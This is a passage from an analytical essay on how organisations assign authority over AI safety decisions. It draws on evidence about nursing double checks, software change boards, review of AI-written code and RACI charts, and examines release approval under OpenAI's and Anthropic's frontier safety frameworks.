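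Compulsory double checks in Sydney made no detectable difference to errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours a day and cost roughly A$2.7 million a year.

When a second check was optional, nurses who chose to do one made fewer errors. Independence can't explain this, because only 7 of those 416 checks were independent. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a second check, so nurses may have asked when they were unsure and paid attention to the answer. But the researchers did not assign checks at random, and nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway.

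The two Australian studies also show how much the measured error rate depends on how researchers count errors. The geriatric trial relied on patient charts and incident reports and found 2 or 3 errors per 1,000 doses. The Sydney observers compared what they saw with the patients' records and found hundreds per 1,000. The drugs, patients and definitions of an error differed, but much of the gap probably comes from errors that nobody reported. An AI company that judges its approval process by the number of incidents its staff report could be similarly misled.

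Safety specialists disagree about whether hospitals should use independent double checks. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, accepts that good studies are scarce but defends selective use of the checks. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is ineffective, a stronger claim than they made. The evidence is too weak to show that independent checks fail, because hardly anyone has studied nurses who actually do them.

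We can learn little about AI companies from the error rates themselves, because a nurse checks a syringe against a prescription that states the right dose, and no such reference exists for a safety filter's settings. Priming is a more general problem and may be worse when the answer is a matter of judgement. An engineering lead who opens a meeting by announcing an 83% cut in false alarms primes the reviewer to focus on that figure. To keep the check independent, the reviewer could choose some of the test cases and estimate the risk before reading the lead's recommendation.

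A thorough independent review takes far longer than signing a form, so a company can't demand one for every change. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews why nurses skip checks or do them badly, and lists heavy workloads, interruptions, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. People who review AI changes are likely to face all of these problems. It seems better to require a thorough independent review of the few changes that could do severe harm, and let staff ask for help with the rest, than to require a signature on everything.

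### Outside boards and peer review in software

Many software companies send changes to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that wrote the changes. In peer review, another engineer reads the change, often someone from the same team. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has compared the two by surveying people in the industry about their own organisations. Its researchers look for statistical links between how an organisation approves changes and how well it delivers software.

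DORA's *streamlining change approval* says that formal approval by an outside board or senior manager slows delivery, and that researchers found no evidence that it is associated with fewer failed changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) gives more detail from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim. Organisations that required outside approval deployed changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem needing a fix, was neither better nor worse. The book concludes that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

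DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. If a release contains forty changes and something breaks, engineers have to work out which of the forty caused it. DORA instead recommends peer review combined with automated tests, and says this also satisfies the separation-of-duties requirement.

This evidence is good on speed but weaker on safety. The surveys show which practices occur together, not what would happen if a company abolished its board. Companies may set up boards because their systems are old, fragile or critical, in which case an average failure rate could mean that the board is helping. The change fail rate also counts a broken button and a serious outage as one failure each, so a board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years would barely affect it.

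High Scalability also cites a UK Financial Conduct Authority study of about a million software changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. A useful board can still have a high approval rate. If 99 proposals in 100 are sound, the reviewer in the earlier invented example, who passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of dangerous ones, would approve about 89% of them. Staff may also withdraw weak proposals before a board sees them. But a board that never refuses anything can improve decisions only by asking questions or by making people prepare more carefully.

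For AI companies, DORA's findings support peer review of frequent changes that staff can quickly reverse, such as small corrections to a system prompt. They don't support leaving the release of a dangerous new model to two colleagues on the same team, because DORA measures the reliability of software, not rare, severe harm to the public. The warning about batches does apply to safety boards, since a board that meets once a month may receive a looser filter, a new model and a dozen other changes together, and have little time to study any of them.

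### Reviewing code that AI writes

Peer review also depends on engineers having time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied review at a medium-sized software company that tried to increase its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, they completed each month. The company placed no limits on their use of AI coding tools.

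He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

The company had also grown, so its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer.

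| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number that received no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read the code in these pull requests, but they were probably reading less closely, since they were approving more and commenting no more often.

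The company's usual measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems. It is also possible that any damage had not shown up yet, since these measures miss security holes, gradual decay and faults that users never report. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out a slower decline.

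This study is the closest of these to the work of an AI developer. A filter's threshold or a model's system prompt may sit in an ordinary code file that an engineer can change through a pull request. The rule requiring a second person's approval could stay in force after that person stops reading the changes, and managers who watched only the number of completed pull requests would not notice. The company was an enthusiastic early user of AI with an unlimited budget for tools, so others may see smaller increases in output, but the same pressure will arise wherever code grows faster than the supply of reviewers.

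He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. A developer could require human review of every change to a file that controls a safeguard. The reviewer would also need protected time, because this rule would not reduce the number of other changes waiting for review.

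AI reviewers can do some of the reviewing, but adding more of them may bring fewer new points than adding more people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, with 45 scientists judging the results. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI therefore kept most of the variety, and 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But a panel of three AIs made only about half of the specific criticisms that the human panel made.

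Reviewing a scientific paper is in some ways closer to judging a safety case than to checking code, because the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For a change to a safeguard, one AI reviewer and one attentive person would probably catch a wider range of problems than two AI reviewers. The person should write down an opinion before reading the AI's so that the AI's doesn't influence it, just as a second nurse should check a dose without hearing the first nurse's figure.

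## RACI charts and executive sponsors: the method and the survey evidence

A second reviewer is little use if nobody knows who the reviewer is or whether a refusal is binding. Many companies try to settle this with a RACI chart, a table with a row for each decision and a column for each role. Letters in the cells show who is Responsible (does the work), Accountable (answers for it and signs off), Consulted (gives a view beforehand) and Informed (hears about it). The chart may list an executive sponsor as Accountable or leave the sponsor out.

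### Building a chart row by row

Each row of a RACI chart needs to be a narrow decision. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) describes a medical technology company where the chief executive, the head of human resources and the heads of business units all thought they controlled headcount. Splitting headcount into several decisions ended the argument. The finance chief approved the yearly staff budget, the head of human resources proposed the total number and approved urgent senior hires, and the unit heads filled posts that had already been approved. At an AI company, a row labelled "model safety" would cause the same kind of argument, while "raise the limit on the weapons filter" is narrow enough to assign.

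A RACI chart is easiest to fill in starting with the A. Only one person should be Accountable for each decision, because two people who both think they have the final say may fight over it or each wait for the other. The remaining letters go to the people who do the work (Responsible), those who know something the others don't (Consulted), and those who need to hear the result (Informed). Everyone else gets an empty cell. Greer and colleagues advise letting the people named in the chart debate the letters themselves. Managers at one e-commerce company instead produced spreadsheets with thousands of rows, which their teams looked at only once.

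Even experienced RACI users disagree about what the letters mean. When Greer and colleagues polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years, half said the Accountable person had the final say and half said the Responsible person did. One partner explained that both words have the same translation in his language. Greer and colleagues also use "Responsible" for the two to four people who debate the decision with the Accountable person, whereas most project managers use it for whoever does the work. A company should write its definitions under the chart. Otherwise, an engineering lead with an R could believe that it gives permission to release a looser filter.

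### A worked chart and its faults

An invented AI company might start with this draft:

| Decision | Engineering lead | Safety officer | Product executive | Chief executive | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening a safety filter | R, A | C | I | – | – |
| Releasing a model | R | C | A | I | I |
| Shutting a model down in an emergency | R | C | C | A | I |

The draft follows the usual rule of exactly one A per row, but it would still be a bad way to make safety decisions.

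In the first row, the engineering lead is both Responsible and Accountable. RACI allows this, and it makes sense for small decisions. Here it breaks separation of duties, because the same person can propose the looser filter, test it and approve it, and nobody else has the authority to reject it.

The safety officer is only Consulted in all three rows. Suppose the officer, like the reviewer in the earlier invented example, objects to 80% of dangerous proposals and 10% of sound ones. If the product executive would otherwise approve every release and heeds half of the officer's objections, 60% of dangerous releases go ahead. If the officer had a veto, 20% would go ahead, but the share of sound releases going ahead would also fall, from 95% to 90%.

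A Consulted role may be even weaker than this. In the method that Greer and colleagues recommend, only the Accountable and Responsible people attend the final meeting, and they pass on what the Consulted people told them. This is a good way to avoid meetings like the one at the medical technology company, where twelve executives argued for 90 minutes without deciding anything. But a safety officer who is only Consulted wouldn't be in the room to correct a colleague who plays down a warning.

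The chart marks the board committee as Informed about releases and shutdowns but gives no deadline. An email the day before a release and a line in the next quarterly report would both count as informing the committee, but only the email would give it a chance to object beforehand.

The shutdown row puts the steps in the wrong order. The engineering lead has to consult two people and get the chief executive's approval before stopping a dangerous model, so the model keeps running if the chief executive can't be reached. Giving one person both the R and the A is much less worrying here than in the first row, because stopping a model usually lowers risk.

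Fixing these faults takes a fifth letter, V for veto, and a fourth row:

| Decision | Engineering lead | Safety officer | Product executive | Chief executive | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening a safety filter | R | V | A | – | I, in a monthly list |
| Releasing a model | R | V | C | A | I, five working days before |
| Shutting a model down in an emergency | R, may stop it alone | A, may stop it alone | I, at once | I, within an hour | I, within a day |
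| Restarting it | R | V | C | A | I, before the restart |

The deadlines, like the company, are invented. Restarting has its own row because the people who may stop the model alone should need prior approval to restart it. The chart uses the words "may stop it alone" because RACI has no letter for a power that either of two people can use. The chart also needs a note on who may overrule a V. If the chief executive can do so without telling anyone, the safety officer is in effect only an adviser. One option is to let only the board committee overrule it, in writing.

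The new chart requires two people to agree before anyone loosens a filter, so it will also block some good changes. The company could save time by letting the safety officer approve a range of filter settings in advance. Bain & Company, a consulting firm, describes a bank that used to send every mailing to its finance and risk departments, even if it was identical to an earlier one. The bank then wrote guidelines that let marketing managers approve most mailings themselves, and only unusual ones still needed approval from those departments. Similarly, an engineering lead could adjust a filter against rude language within agreed limits, while every change to the weapons filter would go to the safety officer.

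Even a V may be worth very little if the safety officer reports to the product executive, which the chart doesn't show.

### Variants that add a veto

RACI has only one letter for deciding, the A. A company that wants its safety officer to be able to refuse a release can give the officer the A, but then the officer also decides when to go ahead and answers for the commercial result. OVIS, a scheme from Boston Consulting Group, avoids this by giving the veto its own letter. The letters stand for Owner, Veto-holder, Influencer and Supporter.

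In RAPID, another popular scheme, the meaning of the A has varied. Bridgespan (2016), which advises non-profit organisations, described the A as a person who must approve a recommendation and can veto it. In Bain's current version, the A stands for "Agree", and the person in that role can't veto the proposal. The person who drafts the proposal must try to satisfy the A. If they can't agree, the objection goes to the single decider, who may accept the risk and go ahead. One of Bain's examples of an A is a safety executive who signs off on a change to working practices. Two managers who learned RAPID from different guides could therefore disagree about whether that executive can stop the change.

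Bain withholds the veto because people who think they have one may wait until the decision is made and then block it, instead of helping to improve the proposal. They may also use it too widely. At a medical device company, the team that checked brochures for regulatory compliance ended up ruling on the colours. These are real problems, and for a change that staff can easily undo, Bain's version seems better than a veto. It also improves on a RACI chart's C, because the decider has to hear the objection. For a release that could do irreversible harm, whether Bain's version is adequate depends on who decides, and a product executive with a launch date to meet is a poor choice.

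McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* argues that RACI gives too many people a vote or a veto. This can be true even though RACI gives a Consulted person no formal power to block anything, because colleagues who don't understand the letters may behave as if it did. McKinsey's replacement, DARE, separates deciders from advisers, recommenders and those who carry out the decision. Advisers are not allowed to delay a decision by asking for more data or analysis, so a safety officer in that role couldn't say "wait until we have tested this", which may be the most useful thing a safety officer can say.

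Bridgespan also lists IMRN (Input, Make, Ratify, Notify), which has separate letters for ratification and notification, while RACI has only the I. CAIRO adds an O to RACI for people who are out of the loop.

Most of the evidence that any of these schemes improves decisions comes from consultants' stories. Greer and colleagues, who have advised more than 100 companies, write that the medical technology company became more agile and made better decisions after it changed its meetings, but they give no measurements. In another case, a senior partner at a venture capital firm dominated the discussion and turned down a start-up that was later worth over a billion dollars. They argue that the junior associate, who had studied the start-up and wanted to invest, should have been Accountable. The story is an example of how a senior person can take over a decision that formally belongs to someone else.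 It can't show that associates usually decide better, because people remember the rejected start-ups that succeeded.

### A RACI chart for AI governance

*AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations* (Engel and Duske, 2025), presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, presents a RACI chart built specifically for AI. Engel and Duske used design science research, in which researchers build something to solve a practical problem and then evaluate it. They drew on existing literature and interviews with nine people who lead AI governance at multinational organisations.

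Their chart covers the main governance activities at two levels, the whole organisation and the individual AI system. They concluded that top executives should hold accountability centrally, while responsibility should be spread among specialised AI roles. In the invented company, that would mean the engineering lead and other specialists do the work on a filter and a top executive signs off.

Nine experienced people can judge whether a chart is realistic or leaves out an important activity, but their opinions can't show that companies with such a chart have fewer accidents. People who run governance programmes at multinationals may also prefer arrangements like their own. "Top executives" includes both a product chief who gains from an early launch and a risk chief who doesn't, and a company that made the first accountable (the A in RACI) would be very different from one that chose the second.

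### Which department owns AI governance

Several organisations have asked companies who is in charge of governing AI, and have received different answers.

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by Fuelle and Sentinella, uses a survey that IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, ran in spring 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures from a survey conducted with McKinsey that excluded China. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, uses a 2025 survey of business leaders in eight countries.

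| Survey | Respondents | Who has primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP, 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, security 5% |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 2025–26 | About 500 organisations | Information security 21%, risk and compliance 19%, AI-specific roles 17%, data and analytics 13%, nobody 5% |
| BSI, 2025 | More than 850 business leaders | 31% of chief executives said that they did |

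Security departments seem to have four times as large a share in the Stanford survey as in the IAPP survey, but much of this gap may come from the wording. The Stanford survey included privacy under "information security", while the IAPP survey listed it as a separate answer. The IAPP, an association of privacy specialists, is also likely to reach companies where privacy teams are important. The share of organisations with no owner fell from 9% to 5% in a year, which is a more reliable comparison because both figures come from the Stanford series. Over the same year, the share that gave the job to a risk or compliance department rose from 13% to 19%.

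A company can name an owner for AI risk and still lack a working system for managing it. Only 24% of the leaders in BSI's survey had an AI governance programme, and large companies were about twice as likely to have one as small and medium-sized ones. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, found that most companies have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk turns into an incident. Those companies could fill in the accountable person (the A) in the release row of the invented chart, but not in the shutdown row.

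Executives and board members also disagree about whether unclear ownership is a problem. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey by Pearl Meyer, a consultancy, in which only 22% of top executives shared board members' concern about it. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey report, said that executives see many departments working on AI and consider that normal, while to board members it looks as if nobody is in charge. Both could be right about the same company. Departments can reasonably share the work, but each important decision still needs one person with the authority to make it.

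Some evidence links clear ownership with better governance. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored organisations from 1 to 4 on how developed their responsible AI practices were. Those with clear ownership, particularly through AI-specific roles or audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6, and those with no clearly accountable department averaged 1.8. The second group is small, roughly 25 organisations if 5% of about 500 had no owner. The comparison is also partly circular, because governance is one of the five things the score measures. A well-run company may also appoint an owner and write good policies without either one causing the other.

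In the IAPP survey, 52% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. The figure was 74% where an ethics and compliance department was in charge, 67% where privacy was and 36% where IT was. Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that ethics and privacy departments are better choices than IT. But the survey didn't measure actual compliance, and lawyers may feel more confident than engineers because they are used to reading laws. Only about 40 respondents can have come from organisations where ethics and compliance led. Confidence also didn't rise steadily with the seniority of the top AI governance employee. It was highest, at 71%, where that person was a senior vice president, and only average where that person was a top executive.

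BSI seems right to conclude that there is little evidence that any one model of governance consistently works better than the others or prevents failures best. The surveys also don't cover who has the power to refuse a release, which matters most for safety decisions. A department can have "primary responsibility" for AI governance without that power. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into everyday decision rights.

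### What an executive sponsor does

A sponsor gets a programme its budget and staff, settles disputes between departments and defends the programme when the company wants to cut costs. None of this requires the power to approve the programme's decisions, although many sponsors have it.

The survey evidence on sponsorship is mainly about profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey and identified 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and called its value significant. These respondents were twice as likely as others to say that their senior leaders were committed to AI projects, for example by championing and funding them over time. This fits the common view that projects need a committed sponsor, but leaders also find it easier to stay committed to projects that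 are making money. The result does not show that a sponsor makes AI safer.

Lack of executive support seems to be a smaller obstacle to responsible AI than lack of knowledge. In Stanford HAI's survey, 14% of respondents named lack of executive support as a main obstacle, while 59% named gaps in knowledge and training and 48% named limited resources. In the IAPP survey, only 10% of respondents said that their board didn't support AI governance, but 35% said that nobody represented it at senior levels. Even when a board supports safety work, there may be nobody to speak for it in the meeting where executives set a launch date, and a sponsor could fill that role.

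### When the sponsor also accepts the risk

A product's sponsor is a poor choice to accept its residual risk, despite often knowing more about it than any other executive and having to answer for its results, because a launch can benefit the sponsor even when the company would do better to wait. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $5 million in sales but give engineers time to fix a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The delay prevents $10 million of expected damage, so the company should wait. But a sponsor whose bonus depends on this year's sales would certainly lose from the delay and would bear very little of the damage.

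In *AI Governance Roles* (2026), Kausar, who advises banks and other financial companies, proposes a partial separation. The business sponsor is accountable for approving a use of AI and putting the system into operation, but a different named person leads the team that tests whether the system works and signs the test report. Kausar's own example shows how this can go wrong. A credit committee approves a lending model after six departments have each done their part, but nobody asks whether the tests covered every customer group the committee is allowing the model to assess. If the sponsor has the final say, the sponsor is responsible for asking, despite having the least reason to want more tests.

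Collibra, a software company, gives the sponsor a weaker role. In an article for IAPP, its head of data privacy says the business team that wants an AI system must take the proposal through review and answer every department's questions. The group as a whole then decides whether the project may begin. This keeps the sponsor from approving the project alone, but Kausar would object that a committee can't answer for a failure the way a named person can. The company could address both concerns by naming one member of the group, other than the sponsor, as Accountable.

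Removing sponsors from risk decisions altogether might leave the safety team without a powerful ally. Kausar warns that governance teams without executive backing end up having to persuade technical staff to follow rules the teams should be able to enforce. The University of Technology Sydney's *AI Governance Snapshot #5* similarly warns that companies may ignore governance bodies that lack formal authority. But a safety officer whose only ally is the product's sponsor may hesitate to use a veto against that sponsor.

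The best arrangement is probably two sponsors. The product executive would sponsor the model, bring the proposal and answer for its sales. Another executive, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, would sponsor the safety team, protect its budget and make sure the chief executive hears its objections. The chief executive would decide when the two disagree. Chief executives want successful launches too, so the conflict would remain, and the largest risks should go to the board committee. A small company without two suitable executives could let the product's sponsor remain Accountable on the RACI chart, provided that the safety officer has a veto and can take a dispute directly to the board.

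### Anthropic's Executive Risk Council

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of the safeguards it planned to adopt for ASL-3, a stricter level of protection for more dangerous models, including an Executive Risk Council "sponsored by executive leadership to oversee security programs". The council's work would follow ISO 27001, an international information security standard, and include periodic reviews of whether the security programme met the company's legal, contractual and internal obligations. The plan did not put the council in charge of model releases.

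Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The council doesn't appear again in the company's public log of changes to its safety policy, which continues to May 2026. Outsiders can't tell from the log whether the council ever met, or whether Anthropic gave its work to another group or dropped the idea. The plan was non-binding, so the omission doesn't mean that the company broke a promise.

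Another item on the 2024 list was much easier to check. Anthropic planned to remove permanent access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Staff who needed access would have to give a reason and get approval, and their access would be temporary. An auditor could test this by looking for anybody who had opened the files without approval. An auditor could not test the council without knowing who sat on it, which decisions it could refuse and who could overrule it, and the plan specified none of these.

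## Who decides at the frontier AI developers, according to their own documents

In their frontier safety frameworks, AI developers are usually more specific about decisions than Anthropic was about its Executive Risk Council. These frameworks are their published policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI gives the final decision on a release to its chief executive, and Anthropic gives it to its chief executive and one other executive. Neither company's board normally votes on a release, though both boards can step in. Google DeepMind and the other large developers publish less about who decides.

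### OpenAI: a group that advises and an executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each, it defines a High level, at which a model would make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical level, at which a model would create a new kind of danger. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

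An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, examines the evidence. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If it is unsure, it can ask for slower and more thorough tests, such as trials by outside experts.
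3. If the model has reached one of the levels, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much residual risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk.
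6. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

On a RACI chart, the group would be Consulted and the chief executive Accountable. OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents a slow group from holding up an urgent safety measure, but it also lets the chief executive release a model before the group has finished its work.

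The group has more influence over some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether unclear cases fall under the framework. If it rules that an update to an old model needs a full assessment, staff have to run the tests, which gives the chief executive evidence that might not otherwise exist.

The chief executive or the chosen delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The one-year terms help OpenAI keep the mix of experienced and new members it wants, but they also make it easy to drop a member who objects too often. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

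OpenAI's approval rules are stricter for some of its computer systems than for its releases. Its security standards for High models include separation of duties for access to systems and data, and say that changes to critical infrastructure should have "multi-person approval and review". The chief executive, however, can approve the release of a dangerous model alone. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a release has already gone through tests and a committee. But a chief executive, like a product's sponsor, has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

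Employees have some chance of noticing if the chief executive rejects the group's advice. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to tell the public why it released the model, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

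### The Safety and Security Committee

The board can reverse only the decisions it knows about. Early notice matters most when OpenAI plans to publish a model's files, because it could not recall them. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but sets no deadline for notifying it of a release.

The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Under those agreements, the committee belongs to the foundation's board and can require extra safeguards for a model, or even halt its release, when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The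 committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's board.

This gives the committee a veto it can use without waiting for the chief executive's decision or showing that anyone broke a rule. But it still needs to hear about a release beforehand, and the framework, which OpenAI wrote six months before the agreements, doesn't guarantee that. A short addition would fix this, such as a rule that the committee receives the group's recommendation at least five working days before any release of a High model.

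### What OpenAI has added since

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for a serious risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second.

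OpenAI refers readers to the earlier framework for details of who approves a release. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, has its own board, which also oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain what would happen if that board objected to a release that the chief executive had approved.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One reason for the urgency was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that, after internal tests, the company thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for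 cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2025 rules on who decides were probably still in force. Those rules require OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Applying this requirement means judging whether the model is Critical and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group advises on both questions, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

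OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds checkpoints earlier in a model's life. It divides the work into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The 2025 framework already covered some models that only staff used, but it mostly tied its safeguard requirements to public release.

OpenAI did not say who carries out these reviews. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group assesses every covered release. Perhaps the reviewers settle easy cases themselves and take hard ones to the group, but the wording would also allow them to leave the group out. OpenAI may clear this up in its planned framework for safety cases in training, which it was still writing in September.

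### Anthropic: two executives who decide together

Anthropic's decisions about severe risk centre on its Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal-only model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. It must explain whether the benefits of these models justify the remaining risks.

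Anthropic's experts draft the report. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. Afterwards they must "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors.

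The approved report shows directors the case for going ahead. With the comments, they can also see which objections staff raised and check whether the two executives dealt with them. OpenAI makes no similar promise to its board in the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy and making sure that safety work has enough resources. The chief executive and the officer both approve a Risk Report, so it seems either could block it. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree.

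Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who was also a co-founder and was then the chief technology officer. Someone with a job like that understands the evidence better than almost any outsider could, and engineers would find it hard to mislead him. But he may also be judging work he directed, which separation of duties exists to prevent. How far Anthropic departs from that principle depends on how closely Kaplan supervises the building of each model.

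The two approvers are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the second approval is less valuable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is another co-founder, and both men have spent years thinking about the same risks at the same company.

Anthropic holds outside reviewers to a much stricter standard. An organisation that reviews a Risk Report, the people who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The policy has no such rules for the officer, and a co-founder could not easily meet them.

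Duties are better separated for complaints. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can choose who receives their report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

### Decisions between Risk Reports

Anthropic often releases models between Risk Reports. In those cases, the officer approves the decision using the company's existing risk assessments. If a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis with the release.

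The rule is looser for internal deployment. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model used by its staff poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff may already have been using the model for some time when the company makes that determination. The next Risk Report must then describe how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

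A Risk Report may appear 30 days after its coverage ends, and the next report up to six months later. If staff begin using a new model the day after coverage ends, and nobody decides that the model is significantly riskier, the public could wait about seven months for an account of the decision to use it, if one appears at all. By then staff may have moved on to a newer model, leaving little to reverse. Directors and trustees may hear about the decision sooner, since Anthropic promises the Trust regular briefings.

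### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis. Suppose a model would create a 1% chance of disaster if it were the only one of its kind, but rivals have already released similar models with weak safeguards. Anthropic could argue that its release would raise the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points (both figures are invented).

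The argument can be sound, but every developer can make it about all the others. Each company would then add a small amount of risk and justify it by citing the rest of the industry, while the total kept growing. The chief executive and the officer also have an interest in accepting the argument, because it lets them keep up with competitors. So it makes sense to require approval from people less involved in the competition. Anthropic must also state in the report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

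The weak point is that the board and the Trust have to approve only if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision, and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties. If the officer judged that the analysis had played a minor role, the two executives could approve the report themselves. Directors and trustees would receive it afterwards and could dispute that judgement, but the model might already be in use.

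OpenAI sets tighter conditions for accepting the same argument but requires no extra approver. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether OpenAI has met these conditions.

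### Outside reviews of Risk Reports

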